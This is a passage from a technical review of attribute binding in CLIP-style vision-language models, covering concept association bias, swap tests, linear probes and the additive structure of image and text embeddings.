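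The link between objects and colours also affects how CLIP recognises objects. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tested the CLIP-RN50 model on photographs of 37 kinds of fruit and vegetables. The researchers combined the 37 names with nine colours to make 333 phrases such as "purple lemon", collected 20 web images for each and removed the irrelevant ones. CLIP correctly identified 81.02% of the fruit and vegetables in the ordinary test images, but only 51.25% in the images showing them in varied colours. For example, a yellow eggplant moved its predictions towards lemon.

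The toy model behaves similarly. A normal eggplant has a cosine of 1 with "eggplant" and 0 with "lemon", while a yellow eggplant scores 0.64 and 0.36. With this much smaller margin, other differences between images could more easily make "lemon" score higher than "eggplant". Still, colour may not explain all of the 30-point drop, because web images of purple lemons are probably unusual in other ways too.

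### Captions that name both objects

If CLIP chooses "purple" because the word matches an eggplant that the caption omits, naming the eggplant in the caption should remove that advantage. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that appears to fit this. On a two-choice version of the natural-colour test, where chance is 50%, CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 71.3% and ViT-B/16 scored 63.1%.

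These scores would make little sense if the captions named only one object. Yamada and colleagues tested nine CLIP models with captions that named one of two objects in a picture. When choosing among five colours, every model gave the unnamed object's colour at least 84% of the time. That colour would also beat the right one in a two-way choice, so two-way accuracy with such captions could be no higher than about 16%. When Yamada and colleagues offered CLIP just "yellow lemon" and "purple lemon" for their example picture, it chose "purple lemon" with high confidence.

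Kang and colleagues do not print the captions for their fruit test. Their caption templates for the images used to train their own method name both objects, as in "red cow and purple ghost" against "red ghost and purple cow". The fruit captions probably have the same form. The test would then compare captions such as "yellow lemon and purple eggplant" and "purple lemon and yellow eggplant", which would make it an ordinary swap test.

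A model that treats its input as a bag of concepts should score 50% on such a test. The extra 13 to 21 points could come from binding, but the images show fruit in its usual colours, so the wrong caption may be identifiable because it is implausible, as some wrong captions in ARO are. SigLIP, also a CLIP-style model, scored only 53.6% on the same test.

### Layout, wording and encoder size

Yamada and colleagues also tried placing the two objects one above the other, placing them diagonally, and making one larger than the other. None of these changes had much effect on the bias. A larger lemon adds more yellow to the picture, but it also adds more of everything else that the word "lemon" already covers. In the toy model, yellow scores highest only if the lemon counts for more than about 2.3 times as much as the eggplant.

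The wording of the prompt made little difference as long as it included the object and the colour. The bias persisted with the bare words "lemon purple", with the nonsensical "The color of purple is lemon", and with a prompt that began "This prompt is random". We would expect this if the text embedding mostly records which concepts the caption mentions.

CLIP favoured "purple" even when the prompt said that the colour of the lemon is *not* purple. That statement is true, so a high score for it isn't an error in itself. But CLIP also favoured "purple" without the "not", and it can't be right both times. Yamada and colleagues conclude that the text encoder seems to ignore negation.

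CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to grade captions, was similarly insensitive to word order. Exchanging the nouns in correct captions or shuffling all the words hardly changed the scores. "A room is walking into the man" received almost the same score as the sensible version. These changes did affect scores from grading methods that compare a caption with human-written ones.

A larger image encoder did not remove the bias. Across the nine CLIP models, accuracy on the right colour ranged from 0.011 to 0.121, and the CAB score from 0.860 to 0.961. Those are early CLIP models. Fathi and colleagues' OpenCLIP model dates from 2022 and also scored within this range on natural colours. Neither study tested SigLIP 2, which does much better than CLIP on some swap tests, so it is unclear how strong the bias is in the newest models of this type.

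Yamada and colleagues also tested whether CLIP keeps the two objects apart before it reduces the picture to one vector. The image encoder has a separate vector for each patch of the picture. They averaged the vectors from the left half and compared the result with captions such as "The color is yellow". Accuracy in identifying the left-hand object's colour fell to 0.209, about the level of guessing, from 0.417 for an average over the whole picture. On the unnatural colours it fell from 0.429 to 0.134. If the left-hand patches described only the left-hand object, accuracy should have risen.

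Yamada and colleagues interpret this as evidence that information about the left-hand object spreads to patches on the right. They may be right, but CLIP's training compares captions only with the final image embedding, so averages of patches may be a poor match for text. On the natural-colour images, the normal embedding scored 0.617 on the same task, so averaging over the whole picture had already lowered the score by 20 points. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether the patches keep the objects separate.

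### Other attributes and everyday photographs

The colour test used only thirteen kinds of fruit and vegetables on white backgrounds, which is a narrow basis for a general claim. To see whether the bias extends beyond colour, Yamada and colleagues also tested parts of objects. They chose eight objects that each have a typical part, such as a plant and its leaves or a camera and its lens, and took 356 images from Rel3D, a set of rendered scenes with two objects in each. CLIP had to complete sentences such as "In this picture, the plant has [mask]" with one of the eight parts. It again tended to choose the part that belonged to the other object in the scene.

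They used the same eight objects to vary the strength of the association. ConceptNet, a database of weighted links between words, supplied five related words for each object in order of strength. For "camera", the list runs from "picture" to "tripod". CLIP was given prompts made of the object and a related word, and chose among the eight words of the same rank. The bias shrank as the links weakened, though not smoothly. The factor √(1 + *a*) predicts this direction. The evidence is only suggestive, because the links in a word database need not match CLIP's own associations, and some of the words, such as "dog", the fifth word for "cat", are hardly attributes.

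Fathi and colleagues covered more kinds of attribute, with 600 samples for each. They generated objects on white backgrounds, discarded those that lacked the intended attribute, and paired the rest. A typical item asks whether a table beside a round clock is square or round. The OpenCLIP model's results, with accuracies in per cent, were:

| Attribute | One object | Two objects: right attribute | Two objects: other object's attribute | CAB |
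|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part | 35.6 | 9.5 | 60.2 | 0.754 |
| Material or texture | 64.4 | 25.9 | 44.5 | 0.593 |
| Shape | 98.0 | 38.2 | 61.9 | 0.619 |
| Size | 82.0 | 33.8 | 66.2 | 0.662 |
| Temperature | 77.0 | 25.8 | 74.2 | 0.742 |

In every row, the model gave the other object's attribute more often than the right one, but the bias was weaker than for natural colours. For shape, size and temperature, the two accuracies add up to about 100%, so guessing between the two attributes would be right half the time, and the model did worse than that on all three. The results for parts are harder to interpret because the model was right only 35.6% of the time even with a single object.

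Fathi and colleagues argue that typical associations cause the bias in all these cases, because the bias disappeared for fruit in unnatural colours. But they tested unusual attributes only for colour. Testing the models on a square clock beside a round table would show whether the same explanation holds for shape.

CLIP can also choose the wrong colour for reasons other than association. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) used images of a single basic shape on a plain background. CLIP usually named the shape's colour correctly, with accuracies of 73%, 92% and 83%. But when the shape was black, white or grey and the background was coloured, it named the background's colour. The lemon explanation does not apply here, because the name of a basic shape does not imply a colour. Vivid colours may affect the image embedding more than black, white and grey do.

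Vividness can't explain every error, however. CLIP matched a photograph of a banana with black-and-white portraits of people to the caption "The color of the banana is black". The photograph comes from VQA-v2, a large set of questions about everyday pictures, which Yamada and colleagues used to look for the bias outside their own images. They turned its questions about colour into captions of this form, with 13 colours to choose from. They drew 100 of CLIP's mistakes at random, inspected the pictures and attributed roughly 50 to concept association bias.

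That figure depends on the researchers' own judgement of each picture. Everyday photographs contain many objects in many colours, so a wrong answer will often match something in the scene by chance, and some of the 50 may be coincidences. The sample also contains only mistakes, so it cannot show how often CLIP takes a colour from the wrong object across all the questions.

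## What probes find in each embedding on its own

A model can fail a swap test because an encoder lost the pairing of colours and objects or because the dot product failed to match the pairings in the two embeddings, and the test does not show which. Koishigarina and colleagues tried to find out by training linear probes on image embeddings alone and on text embeddings alone.

### One probe per object

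They used the same three sets of rendered scenes as in their swap tests, with captions such as "blue cylinder and red cube". For the colour of the cube in CLEVR images, the procedure was:

1. Keep only the two-object scenes that contain a cube.
2. Run CLIP's frozen image encoder on each picture and store the embedding.
3. Set aside about a tenth of the combinations of two coloured objects for testing, and another tenth for choosing the training settings.
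4. On the remaining scenes, train a linear classifier with eight outputs, one for each colour.
5. Count how often its top choice is the cube's colour in the test scenes.

They did the same for spheres and cylinders and averaged the three accuracies, then repeated everything with captions and the text encoder. For PUG:SPARE, they trained twelve probes of each kind, one per animal. The table shows the probes' accuracy on the test scenes and, for comparison, ViT-L/14's swap-test accuracy on the same scenes.

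| Scenes | Image probe, ViT-B/32 | Image probe, ViT-L/14 | Text probe, ViT-B/32 | Text probe, ViT-L/14 | Swap test, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| PUG:SPAR | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| PUG:SPARE | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The PUG:SPAR row is the weakest evidence because its scenes contain the left-right shortcut. On PUG:SPARE, which lacks the shortcut, the ViT-L/14 image probes still gave the right colour 95% of the time.

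The PUG:SPARE swap test left open whether CLIP detected the animals' colours at all. A probe can name the elephant's colour from the image embedding, so the embedding must contain the colours. If CLIP's score doesn't reflect them, that is also a failure of matching.

The test scenes contained new pairs of objects, but the probes had been trained on scenes containing the same individual objects. For example, "brown cube and red cylinder" might appear only in the test set, but brown cubes appeared in training beside other objects. The results therefore show that a probe can read the cube's colour when the cube appears beside a different object, but not that it could do so for a combination of colour and shape that was absent from training.

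Probes can also score well by memorising their training examples. Belinkov describes control tasks, which train a probe on labels it can only memorise, to show how much of its accuracy could come from memorisation. Koishigarina and colleagues' train-test split makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, at least for a bag of concepts. When "red cube and blue sphere" is in the CLEVR test set, there is about an 80% chance that "blue cube and red sphere" is in the training set. A probe that had memorised the cube's colour for that set of concepts would then wrongly predict "blue" for the test example.

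### What a bag of concepts would score

Koishigarina and colleagues compare these accuracies with 0.12, the rate for guessing among eight colours. That is too low a bar, since a probe on a bag of concepts only has to guess between the scene's two colours. In CLEVR, both objects have the same colour in one combination out of eight, and then there is nothing to guess. The expected accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{8} + \frac{7}{8}\times\frac{1}{2} \approx 0.56.$$

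In PUG:SPARE the two colours always differ, so the figure is 0.50. CLIP's results are far above both.

Koishigarina and colleagues also built a bag-of-concepts control. They randomly initialised image and text encoders with CLIP's architecture and trained each one to predict which colours were in its input, but not which object had which colour. For a red cube and a blue sphere, the target was half red and half blue. Then they froze the encoders and trained the usual per-object probes on the embeddings.

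On CLEVR, these control probes scored 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text, while probes on CLIP's own embeddings scored 0.96 and 1.00. Koishigarina and colleagues conclude from this difference that a bag of concepts lacks the structure that binding needs. But both control scores are above 0.56, and the text score is well above it, so the encoders evidently kept some of the pairing even though their training never rewarded it.

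To see how much, suppose that a probe knows both colours, reads the pairing correctly in a share *p* of the scenes and guesses in the rest. Its accuracy is then 0.56 + 0.44*p*, which gives these values of *p*:

| Encoder | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to report colours | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

By this estimate, a probe can still recover the pairing for about two thirds of the captions when the encoder's training doesn't reward binding colours to objects. One likely reason is that the colour always comes directly before its object in these captions. A text encoder mixes information from neighbouring words, and training it to report colours doesn't reward removing the traces of that mixing. The figures are rough because each CLEVR probe had only about 13 test combinations. Each PUG:SPARE probe had about 62.

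Other kinds of network behave similarly. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one condition every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in the resulting embeddings with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% after training on the same amount of mixed-tense text and 50% by chance. Much of the information came from the encoders' pretrained word vectors. When these were replaced with random vectors, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%, still above chance.

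Uselis and colleagues likewise got high probe accuracies from untrained encoders. High accuracy alone is therefore weaker evidence that CLIP learned to bind than the gap between CLIP and a control. For images, the gap is 30 points (0.96 for CLIP against 0.66 for the control). For text, it is only 15 points, but CLIP's score is already at the maximum, so these short captions can't measure how much better its text encoder is.

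### Scenes with up to ten objects

Text and image probes differ more when captions are longer and scenes contain more objects. Koishigarina and colleagues generated CLEVR scenes with two to ten objects, 5,000 scenes for each object count, and trained new probes on each set. Text probes scored above 0.8 on every set, while image probes fell gradually from about 0.9 with two objects to about 0.6 with ten.

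That decline is partly because the task is harder with more objects. A scene with ten objects has three or four cubes on average, and the cube probe's answer counted as correct only if it gave all their colours. About six of the eight colours occur in such a scene, so a probe using only information about which colours were present would almost never give the right set. An accuracy of 0.6 on this task is impressive, even though it is much lower than the two-object score.

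Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that probes do better on text embeddings than on image embeddings because a caption has separate words for each object, whereas an image encoder has to disentangle objects that overlap.

### One red sphere among green spheres and red cubes

Another test of image embeddings uses a task from research on human vision. People can spot a green circle among red circles at once, however many there are. Finding a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes is slower. The target shares its colour with the cubes and its shape with the other spheres, so only the combination is unique. Psychologists call this second task conjunctive search.

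*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested four chat models that accept images, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, on both kinds of search. The models were perfect on the easy kind. On conjunctive search they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and accuracy dropped substantially as more objects were added. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that uses CLIP ViT-L/14 as its image encoder, did very poorly. Its failure could come from CLIP's representation of the picture or from how the language model uses that representation.

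Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear probes on CLIP's image embeddings to tell whether a scene included the red sphere, which half the scenes did. They trained a separate probe for each number of objects from 5 to 50, in steps of five, with 800 training images and 100 test images each. They also ran a version with coloured letters. In both versions, accuracy stayed above 0.80 for up to 35 objects. With 100 test images, a score of 0.80 has a margin of error of about eight points, so it is clearly above the chance level of 0.50.

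Accuracy was at chance on the same images when CLIP's similarity score was used to pick between the caption "This image contains a red sphere and green spheres and red cubes" and the same sentence without the red sphere. Probes on an untrained copy of the network also performed at chance. This makes the search result easier to interpret than the two-object result in one respect, because whatever the probes on the trained network used must have come from CLIP's training.

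Koishigarina and colleagues argue that a bag of concepts could not support this search, because "red", "green", "sphere" and "cube" all occur in the scene with or without the target. That holds if the bag records only which concepts are present. It fails if the bag also records amounts. Take a scene with 17 red cubes and 18 green spheres:

| | Red objects | Cubes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the red sphere | 17 | 17 | 0 |
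| With the red sphere | 18 | 17 | 1 |

The difference is one in every scene with the target and zero in every other scene. A linear probe can subtract one amount from another, so it could solve the task without any information about which colour goes with which shape. It is unclear whether CLIP's image embedding encodes amounts precisely enough for this in a scene with 35 objects.

The experimenter could settle the matter by replacing one red cube and one green sphere with a red sphere and a green cube, instead of adding a red sphere. The numbers of red objects, green objects, cubes and spheres would stay the same, and only the pairing of colour and shape would change. Until someone runs that version, the two-object probes are the stronger evidence for binding in images, because each two-object scene can be compared with one that differs only in having the colours swapped.

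### Image and text probes point in different directions

*Understanding AI from the Inside* stresses that a probe can extract information the model doesn't depend on. CLIP's similarity score provides a direct check. On PUG:SPARE, the image probes score 0.95, the text probes 1.00 and the similarity score 0.50. Both embeddings therefore contain information about which colour belongs to which object, but the similarity score does not use it.

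A little algebra shows how this can happen. Take a scene and its swap, with image embeddings $x$ and $x'$ and caption embeddings $y$ and $y'$. The binding margins of the two images are $x\cdot(y-y')$ and $x'\cdot(y'-y)$, and their average is

$$\frac{(x-x')\cdot(y-y')}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert\,\lVert y-y'\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the difference of the images and the difference of the captions. If the encoders ignored the pairing, one of the two lengths would be zero. But the average margin is also zero if both lengths are substantial and the two differences are at right angles.

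The embeddings of correct and swapped captions are close together but clearly not identical. Lo measured the distance between them in 18 text encoders and found averages from 0.195 to 0.321. The average for CLIP ViT-L/14 was 0.293, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.96. A linear probe can still separate the captions perfectly because it can give a large weight to a small but consistent difference, which the similarity score can't do.

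Suppose the two images are also 0.3 apart. If the difference between the images pointed in the same direction as the difference between the captions, the average margin would be 0.044, which is large given the narrow range of CLIP's similarity scores. If the cosine between the two differences were 0.1, the margin would be only 0.004, and a slight tendency for one caption to score higher in general could outweigh it.

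Koishigarina and colleagues measured something close to this angle. A linear probe has a list of weights for each colour, which defines a direction in the embedding space. They joined the weights of all the image probes into one long vector, did the same for the text probes, and computed the cosine between the two. The cosine was 0.20 for CLEVR, 0.18 for PUG:SPAR and 0.09 for PUG:SPARE, so the directions that reveal an object's colour in image embeddings are nearly at right angles to those in caption embeddings.

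Many different sets of probe weights can classify the same scenes correctly, so two probes could have different weights even if images and captions encoded the pairing identically. This probably isn't the main reason for the low cosines, since they rose to between 0.65 and 0.78 once Koishigarina and colleagues applied a trained linear map to the text embeddings. The slight similarity before the map may not reflect binding, because any probe for the cube's colour has to detect redness, and CLIP's image and text embeddings already match fairly well on whether something red is present.

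### A decoder that mixes up the adjectives

The near-perfect results from the text probes seem to contradict an earlier study. In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) trained T5-large, a language model, to reconstruct whole captions from their embeddings. The training captions came from Conceptual Captions, a set of about three million image descriptions from the web.

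They then tested this decoder on 18,100 simple prompts with randomly matched nouns, so it could not rely on common pairings. The table shows the percentage of prompts it reproduced exactly.

| Prompt type | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| "an orange cat" | 38.2 | 81.8 |
| "a cat and a dog" | 13.4 | 48.4 |
| "an orange cat and a brown dog" | 17.8 | 23.6 |

Exact reproduction is a strict standard, because a single wrong noun counts as a failure. Kamath and colleagues therefore separately examined the cases where the decoder produced all the right words, using prompts in which each attribute has to go with the right object. The decoder arranged the words wrongly in 51.8% of these cases for ViT-B/32 and 55.5% for ViT-L/14, which is about what guessing between two objects would give. By this measure, CLIP's text embedding seems to capture which concepts a prompt contains but not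 which attribute belongs to which object.

It is odd that the decoder did worse than the linear probe, because the decoder is much more powerful. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates three questions about an embedding: whether some information is present, whether a linear classifier can read it, and how complex a decoder must be to extract it. When the two disagree, usually the complex decoder recovers something that the linear probe misses. Here the linear probe succeeded, so the pairing must be present for at least some captions, and the decoder's failure needs another explanation.

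The most likely explanation is that the probe and the decoder had to learn different things. A text probe for CLEVR deals with one object, eight colours and one sentence pattern, and its training and test captions have the same form. Each object has its own probe, so the directions used to read colour can differ between cubes and spheres. Kamath and colleagues' decoder had to learn a general way of reading which adjective goes with which noun, using web captions, and then apply it to unfamiliar combinations. Web captions give it little practice at this, because general knowledge of language is often enough to place an adjective. They acknowledge that T5's bias towards likely sentences may also have affected its output.

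The decoder's errors come partly from CLIP's vectors. Kamath and colleagues trained another text encoder to produce single vectors that T5 could turn back into captions. A decoder trained on the same web captions reproduced 92.9% of the prompts exactly from this encoder's vectors, averaged over the prompt types without counting or negation. The average for CLIP ViT-L/14 was 28.5%. So a single vector can hold these captions in a form that a decoder can learn to recover, but CLIP's vectors mostly do not.

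The two studies' results are consistent if CLIP's text embeddings encode which colour goes with which object differently for different words. A probe trained on a few objects and colours could then learn the right directions for those words, while a decoder trained on general text would find no rule that carries over to new ones. Training a linear probe on some nouns and testing it on others would check this. Generalising to new nouns matters because CLIP's score has to work for every caption without special training on its nouns.

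Kamath and colleagues also checked whether CLIP matches captions to images better when the decoder can reconstruct the captions. They collected 600 pairs of photographs whose captions differ in one word, such as "a person before opening an umbrella" and "a person after opening an umbrella". ViT-L/14 failed to match both images to their captions 83% of the time when the decoder got either caption wrong, and 47% of the time when the decoder got both right. The researchers conclude that good matching requires an embedding from which the caption can be recovered, but that this is not sufficient.

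The first half of that conclusion is less certain, because the decoder may miss information that is there, as the text probes suggest. The second half agrees with Koishigarina and colleagues' results. But none of these photograph pairs tests which of two objects has which colour, and the per-object probes have so far used only rendered scenes, where every combination of colours and objects is available for training. No one has yet tested whether CLIP's embeddings of ordinary photographs hold the pairing as reliably.

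## How one vector combines several objects

Linear probes can recover which colour belongs to which object from either CLIP's image embeddings or its text embeddings, but the similarity score does not reflect this pairing. The way an encoder fits two objects into one vector helps explain this. Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP's embedding of a scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object. Most of each object's vector is itself a sum of vectors for its concepts, such as "red" plus "cube". The pairing is encoded in the small remainder, which seems to follow no simple rule.

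### Adding up concepts and objects

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, had already found such sums in CLIP's embeddings of phrases about a single object. They approximated the embedding of "a red car", for example, as a constant vector plus one vector for "red" and one for "car". They proved that averaging gives the closest such approximation. The vector for "red" is then the average embedding of all the red phrases minus the average embedding of all the phrases.

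Trager and colleagues tested the idea on MIT-States, a set of photographs whose labels each combine an adjective and a noun. CLIP ViT-L/14 normally compares each photograph with 28,175 phrases, one per combination. When the researchers replaced the phrases with sums built from 360 vectors, CLIP chose the right combination for 11.5% of the photographs instead of 7.7%. On UT Zappos, a set of shoe photographs, accuracy fell slightly, from 12.4% to 10.8%. Sums lose little accuracy here because each label describes one object, so there is no second object to confuse it with.

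Uselis and colleagues extended this to scenes with two objects. Their hypothesis has two levels:

$$x_{\text{red cube, blue sphere}} \approx u_{\text{red cube}} + u_{\text{blue sphere}}, \qquad u_{\text{red cube}} \approx u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{cube}}$$

The method estimates the vector for a red cube by averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contain one. The other object varies from scene to scene, so it adds about the same amount to every object's average and hardly affects the differences between those averages. The vectors for "red" and "cube" are estimated the same way. One version keeps a separate average for each position, such as left and right in a picture or first and second in a caption.

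R² measures the fit as the share of the variation between scene embeddings that the sums reproduce. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for always predicting the average embedding. The table shows the position-specific results for CLIP ViT-B/32 on simple two-object captions and on the coloured animals of PUG:SPARE. The untrained encoders have the same architecture but random weights.

| Encoder | R² from object vectors | R² from concept vectors |
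|---|---|---|
| CLIP, text | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Untrained, text | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| CLIP, images | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Untrained, images | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Training makes the embeddings more additive, but much of the additivity comes from the architecture alone. An untrained encoder largely blends the contributions of its patches or words, which is close to adding them. Replacing the embeddings with random vectors gave an R² of about 0.01, so the good fit does not come merely from using many averages. Models trained without captions can also be additive. DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, reached an R² of 0.86 from object vectors on the same pictures.

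Without separate averages for each position, the text figures hardly change, but the image figures fall to 0.75 from objects and 0.30 from concepts. Position matters because a vector that encodes "blue on the left" and "elephant on the left" effectively encodes a blue elephant. Some of the 0.71 fit from concepts may therefore already reflect pairing information. That part is probably small, since position adds only nine points to the fit from objects, and object vectors can express anything that concept vectors can. For the same reason, position alone can't explain the fall to 0.30, which may come from how the averages were combined.

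The additive structure also appears in less artificial pictures. Uselis and colleagues used an image generator to make 625 product photographs of two patterned objects, such as a striped mug beside a floral vase. They added the two objects' vectors and checked which of four real embeddings was closest to the sum: the correct scene, the scene with the patterns swapped, or either of two random scenes. The correct scene was closest 81% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a perfect bag of concepts.

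In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested additivity on a much larger scale, with objects and backgrounds instead of pairs of objects. They pasted cut-out objects onto photographs of places to make 300,000 composite images, then compared each composite's embedding with the sum of its two parts' embeddings. The average cosine similarity was 0.82 for CLIP ViT-B/16 and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, compared with 0.66 to 0.75 for encoders of the same size trained without captions.

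These cosines are less impressive than they look, because CLIP's image embeddings all lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated images have fairly similar embeddings. If every pair of image embeddings had a cosine of 0.5, the sum of two would have a cosine of 0.58 with an unrelated third. R² avoids this problem because it measures variation around the average embedding.

### What the concept vectors leave out

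If an encoder only added together one fixed vector for each concept, a scene would have the same embedding after two objects swapped colours, because the order of addition makes no difference.

Labels for single objects run into the same problem. Trager and colleagues showed that phrase embeddings are exactly additive only if the model treats the adjective and the noun as independent, given the image. That is reasonable for a picture of one red cube. It is wrong for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, where "red" goes with "cube" but not with "sphere". If *s* is the dot product of the picture's embedding with a label's embedding, before any rescaling, then additive labels must satisfy

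$$s(\text{red cube}) + s(\text{blue sphere}) = s(\text{blue cube}) + s(\text{red sphere}).$$

The two true labels therefore can't both score higher than both false ones, however good the image encoder is.

To hold a pairing, an object's vector needs something beyond its concepts. Call this remainder *e*, so that the vector for a red cube is $u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{cube}} + e_{\text{red cube}}$. If *x* is the embedding of the scene and *x*′ that of its swap, all the concept vectors cancel in the difference:

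$$x - x' \approx (e_{\text{red cube}} + e_{\text{blue sphere}}) - (e_{\text{blue cube}} + e_{\text{red sphere}})$$

The same holds for the captions, with the text encoder's own remainders. The average binding margin of a scene and its swap comes from these two differences, so it depends only on how large the remainders are and on whether the two encoders' remainders point the same way. The concept vectors have no effect on it, even though they account for most of the variation in both encoders.

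The remainders are fairly small, but a probe can still detect them. Using object vectors instead of concept vectors raises R² by 8 points for text and 13 points for images.

### Editing and removing objects

If a scene's embedding is a sum of object vectors, it should be possible to exchange one object for another by arithmetic. Uselis and colleagues tried this by changing one property of an object, for example turning a red cube into a green one:

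$$\tilde{x} = x - u_{\text{red cube}} + u_{\text{green cube}}$$

They then checked whether the real embedding closest to each edited embedding was that of the intended scene. For ViT-B/32, when the two objects shared no concept, this was true for essentially every CLEVR scene and 99% of captions. Linear probes trained on real embeddings also classified the edited ones correctly 98% to 99% of the time.

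The edits worked much less well when the two objects shared a concept, as a red cube and a red sphere do. In these cases, the closest embedding was the right one for only 38% of CLEVR images and 73% of captions. With ViT-L/14, the figure for images was 10%. Uselis and colleagues suggest that the objects interfere because they use overlapping directions. Partial edits, which subtract and add less than the full vectors, often worked better in these scenes. This would make sense if two red objects together produce less than twice the redness of one, so that subtracting the full redness of one object removes too much.

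Even the successful edits provide little evidence about binding. The edit doesn't change the blue sphere, and the part of the vector it keeps already favours the intended scene over the swapped one. An edit that only exchanged "red" for "green" could therefore also succeed.

Object vectors can also be computed from scenes with a single object. Edits with these vectors found the right scene 97% of the time for CLEVR images and 96% of the time for captions. However, the probes read only 69% of the edited caption embeddings correctly, so the embedding of "a red cube" alone is not quite the vector that a red cube adds to a longer caption. This may help explain a result in Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering*. They searched for images of multi-object scenes using either the embedding of the full caption or the average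 of the embeddings of its separate object phrases. The right image was in the top ten for 23.0% of searches with the full caption but only 9.4% of searches with the average.

The removal experiment is a better test of where the pairing is. Uselis and colleagues subtracted either the concept vectors or the object vectors from each scene's embedding, then trained new linear probes on what was left. One set of probes had to identify the concepts in the scene and another the objects, meaning combinations such as "blue elephant". An answer counted as correct only if everything in the scene scored higher than everything absent from it. As a control, they also subtracted the vectors of randomly chosen concepts or objects. The results for CLIP ViT-B/32 were:

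| Subtracted | Text: concepts | Text: objects | Images: concepts | Images: objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| The scene's concept vectors | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| The scene's object vectors | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Random concept vectors | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Random object vectors | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

A probe can identify a blue elephant even when another probe can't detect blue in general. The remainders of all the blue objects average out to about zero, so no single direction represents "blue" any more, but each combination of colour and animal still has its own direction. PUG:SPARE has only 96 such combinations, which fit easily into 512 dimensions.

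The linear probe's failure after the object vectors are subtracted is less informative. A linear probe distinguishes objects by the differences between their average embeddings, and the subtraction removes those averages, so the probe would fail with almost any encoder. It failed just as completely with the untrained encoders.

After the concept vectors were removed, probes on the untrained image encoder still identified the objects with an accuracy of 0.66, compared with 0.71 before. Some of the pairing in the remainder is therefore present without any training, and the baseline for CLIP's 0.85 is 0.66. The difference is much larger for text, where accuracy is 0.26 for the untrained encoder and 0.99 for CLIP. A separate set of image results for PUG:SPARE is a little weaker, with accuracy falling from 0.88 to 0.73 when the concept vectors are removed.

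### Predicting the embedding of an unfamiliar combination

The remainders might still follow a rule. If they did, someone who knew the embeddings of red cubes, blue cubes and red spheres could work out the embedding of a blue sphere. Uselis and colleagues tested this by training a small neural network to predict CLIP's embeddings from labels:

1. List all the combinations of the two concepts, such as colour and shape, and set some aside. The share available for training ranged from 10% to 90%.
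2. Train the network on scenes made only of the available combinations. Its input is a list of labels, such as "red, cube, blue, sphere", and its target is CLIP's embedding of that scene.
3. Have the network predict embeddings for scenes made only of the combinations set aside.
4. Apply linear probes, trained on CLIP's real embeddings, to the predicted ones.

The network had one hidden layer, and Uselis and colleagues tried many sizes of it, up to 4,096 units. They also tried two methods based on decision trees. The best accuracies were:

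| Predictor | Images: concepts | Images: objects | Text: concepts | Text: objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.97 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| XGBoost (trees) | 0.94 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Random forest (trees) | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

The predicted embeddings nearly always contained the right colours and shapes, but seldom the right objects. For image embeddings, accuracy on objects never exceeded 20%, even with the largest networks and the most training data. This was no better than guessing how the colours and shapes were paired. A predictor that got both colours and both shapes right, but ranked the four possible objects at random, would place the two real objects above the two swapped ones one time in six, or 17% of the time.

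Uselis and colleagues call the mapping from a scene's concepts to its embedding the binding function, and conclude that CLIP's is highly complex. In a plain-language summary, they describe CLIP as essentially memorising each combination separately. They infer that the image and text encoders learn incompatible binding functions, so their embeddings don't match for unseen combinations. This would explain why probes on either encoder succeed while the similarity score, which depends on the two encoders' embeddings matching, fails.

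The first half of this argument has better support than the second. The predictors did fail, but Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that complexity here is relative to the methods tried. Another method might find a rule that these missed. The datasets are also small. CLEVR has only 24 combinations of colour and shape, so even at 90% coverage the network saw about 22, which may be too few to reveal a rule. However, the same kind of network easily predicted the embeddings of models that were trained from scratch and did learn to bind.

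The second half is an inference, because irregularity alone does not prove that the two encoders' codes differ. The encoders could share an irregular code if training had matched them one combination at a time. DINOv2's embeddings were just as hard to predict, with an accuracy of 0.10 on objects, which suggests that an image encoder can develop an irregular code without being trained to match captions. Koishigarina and colleagues measured a low cosine similarity between the weights of image and text probes, which is more direct evidence that the codes differ.

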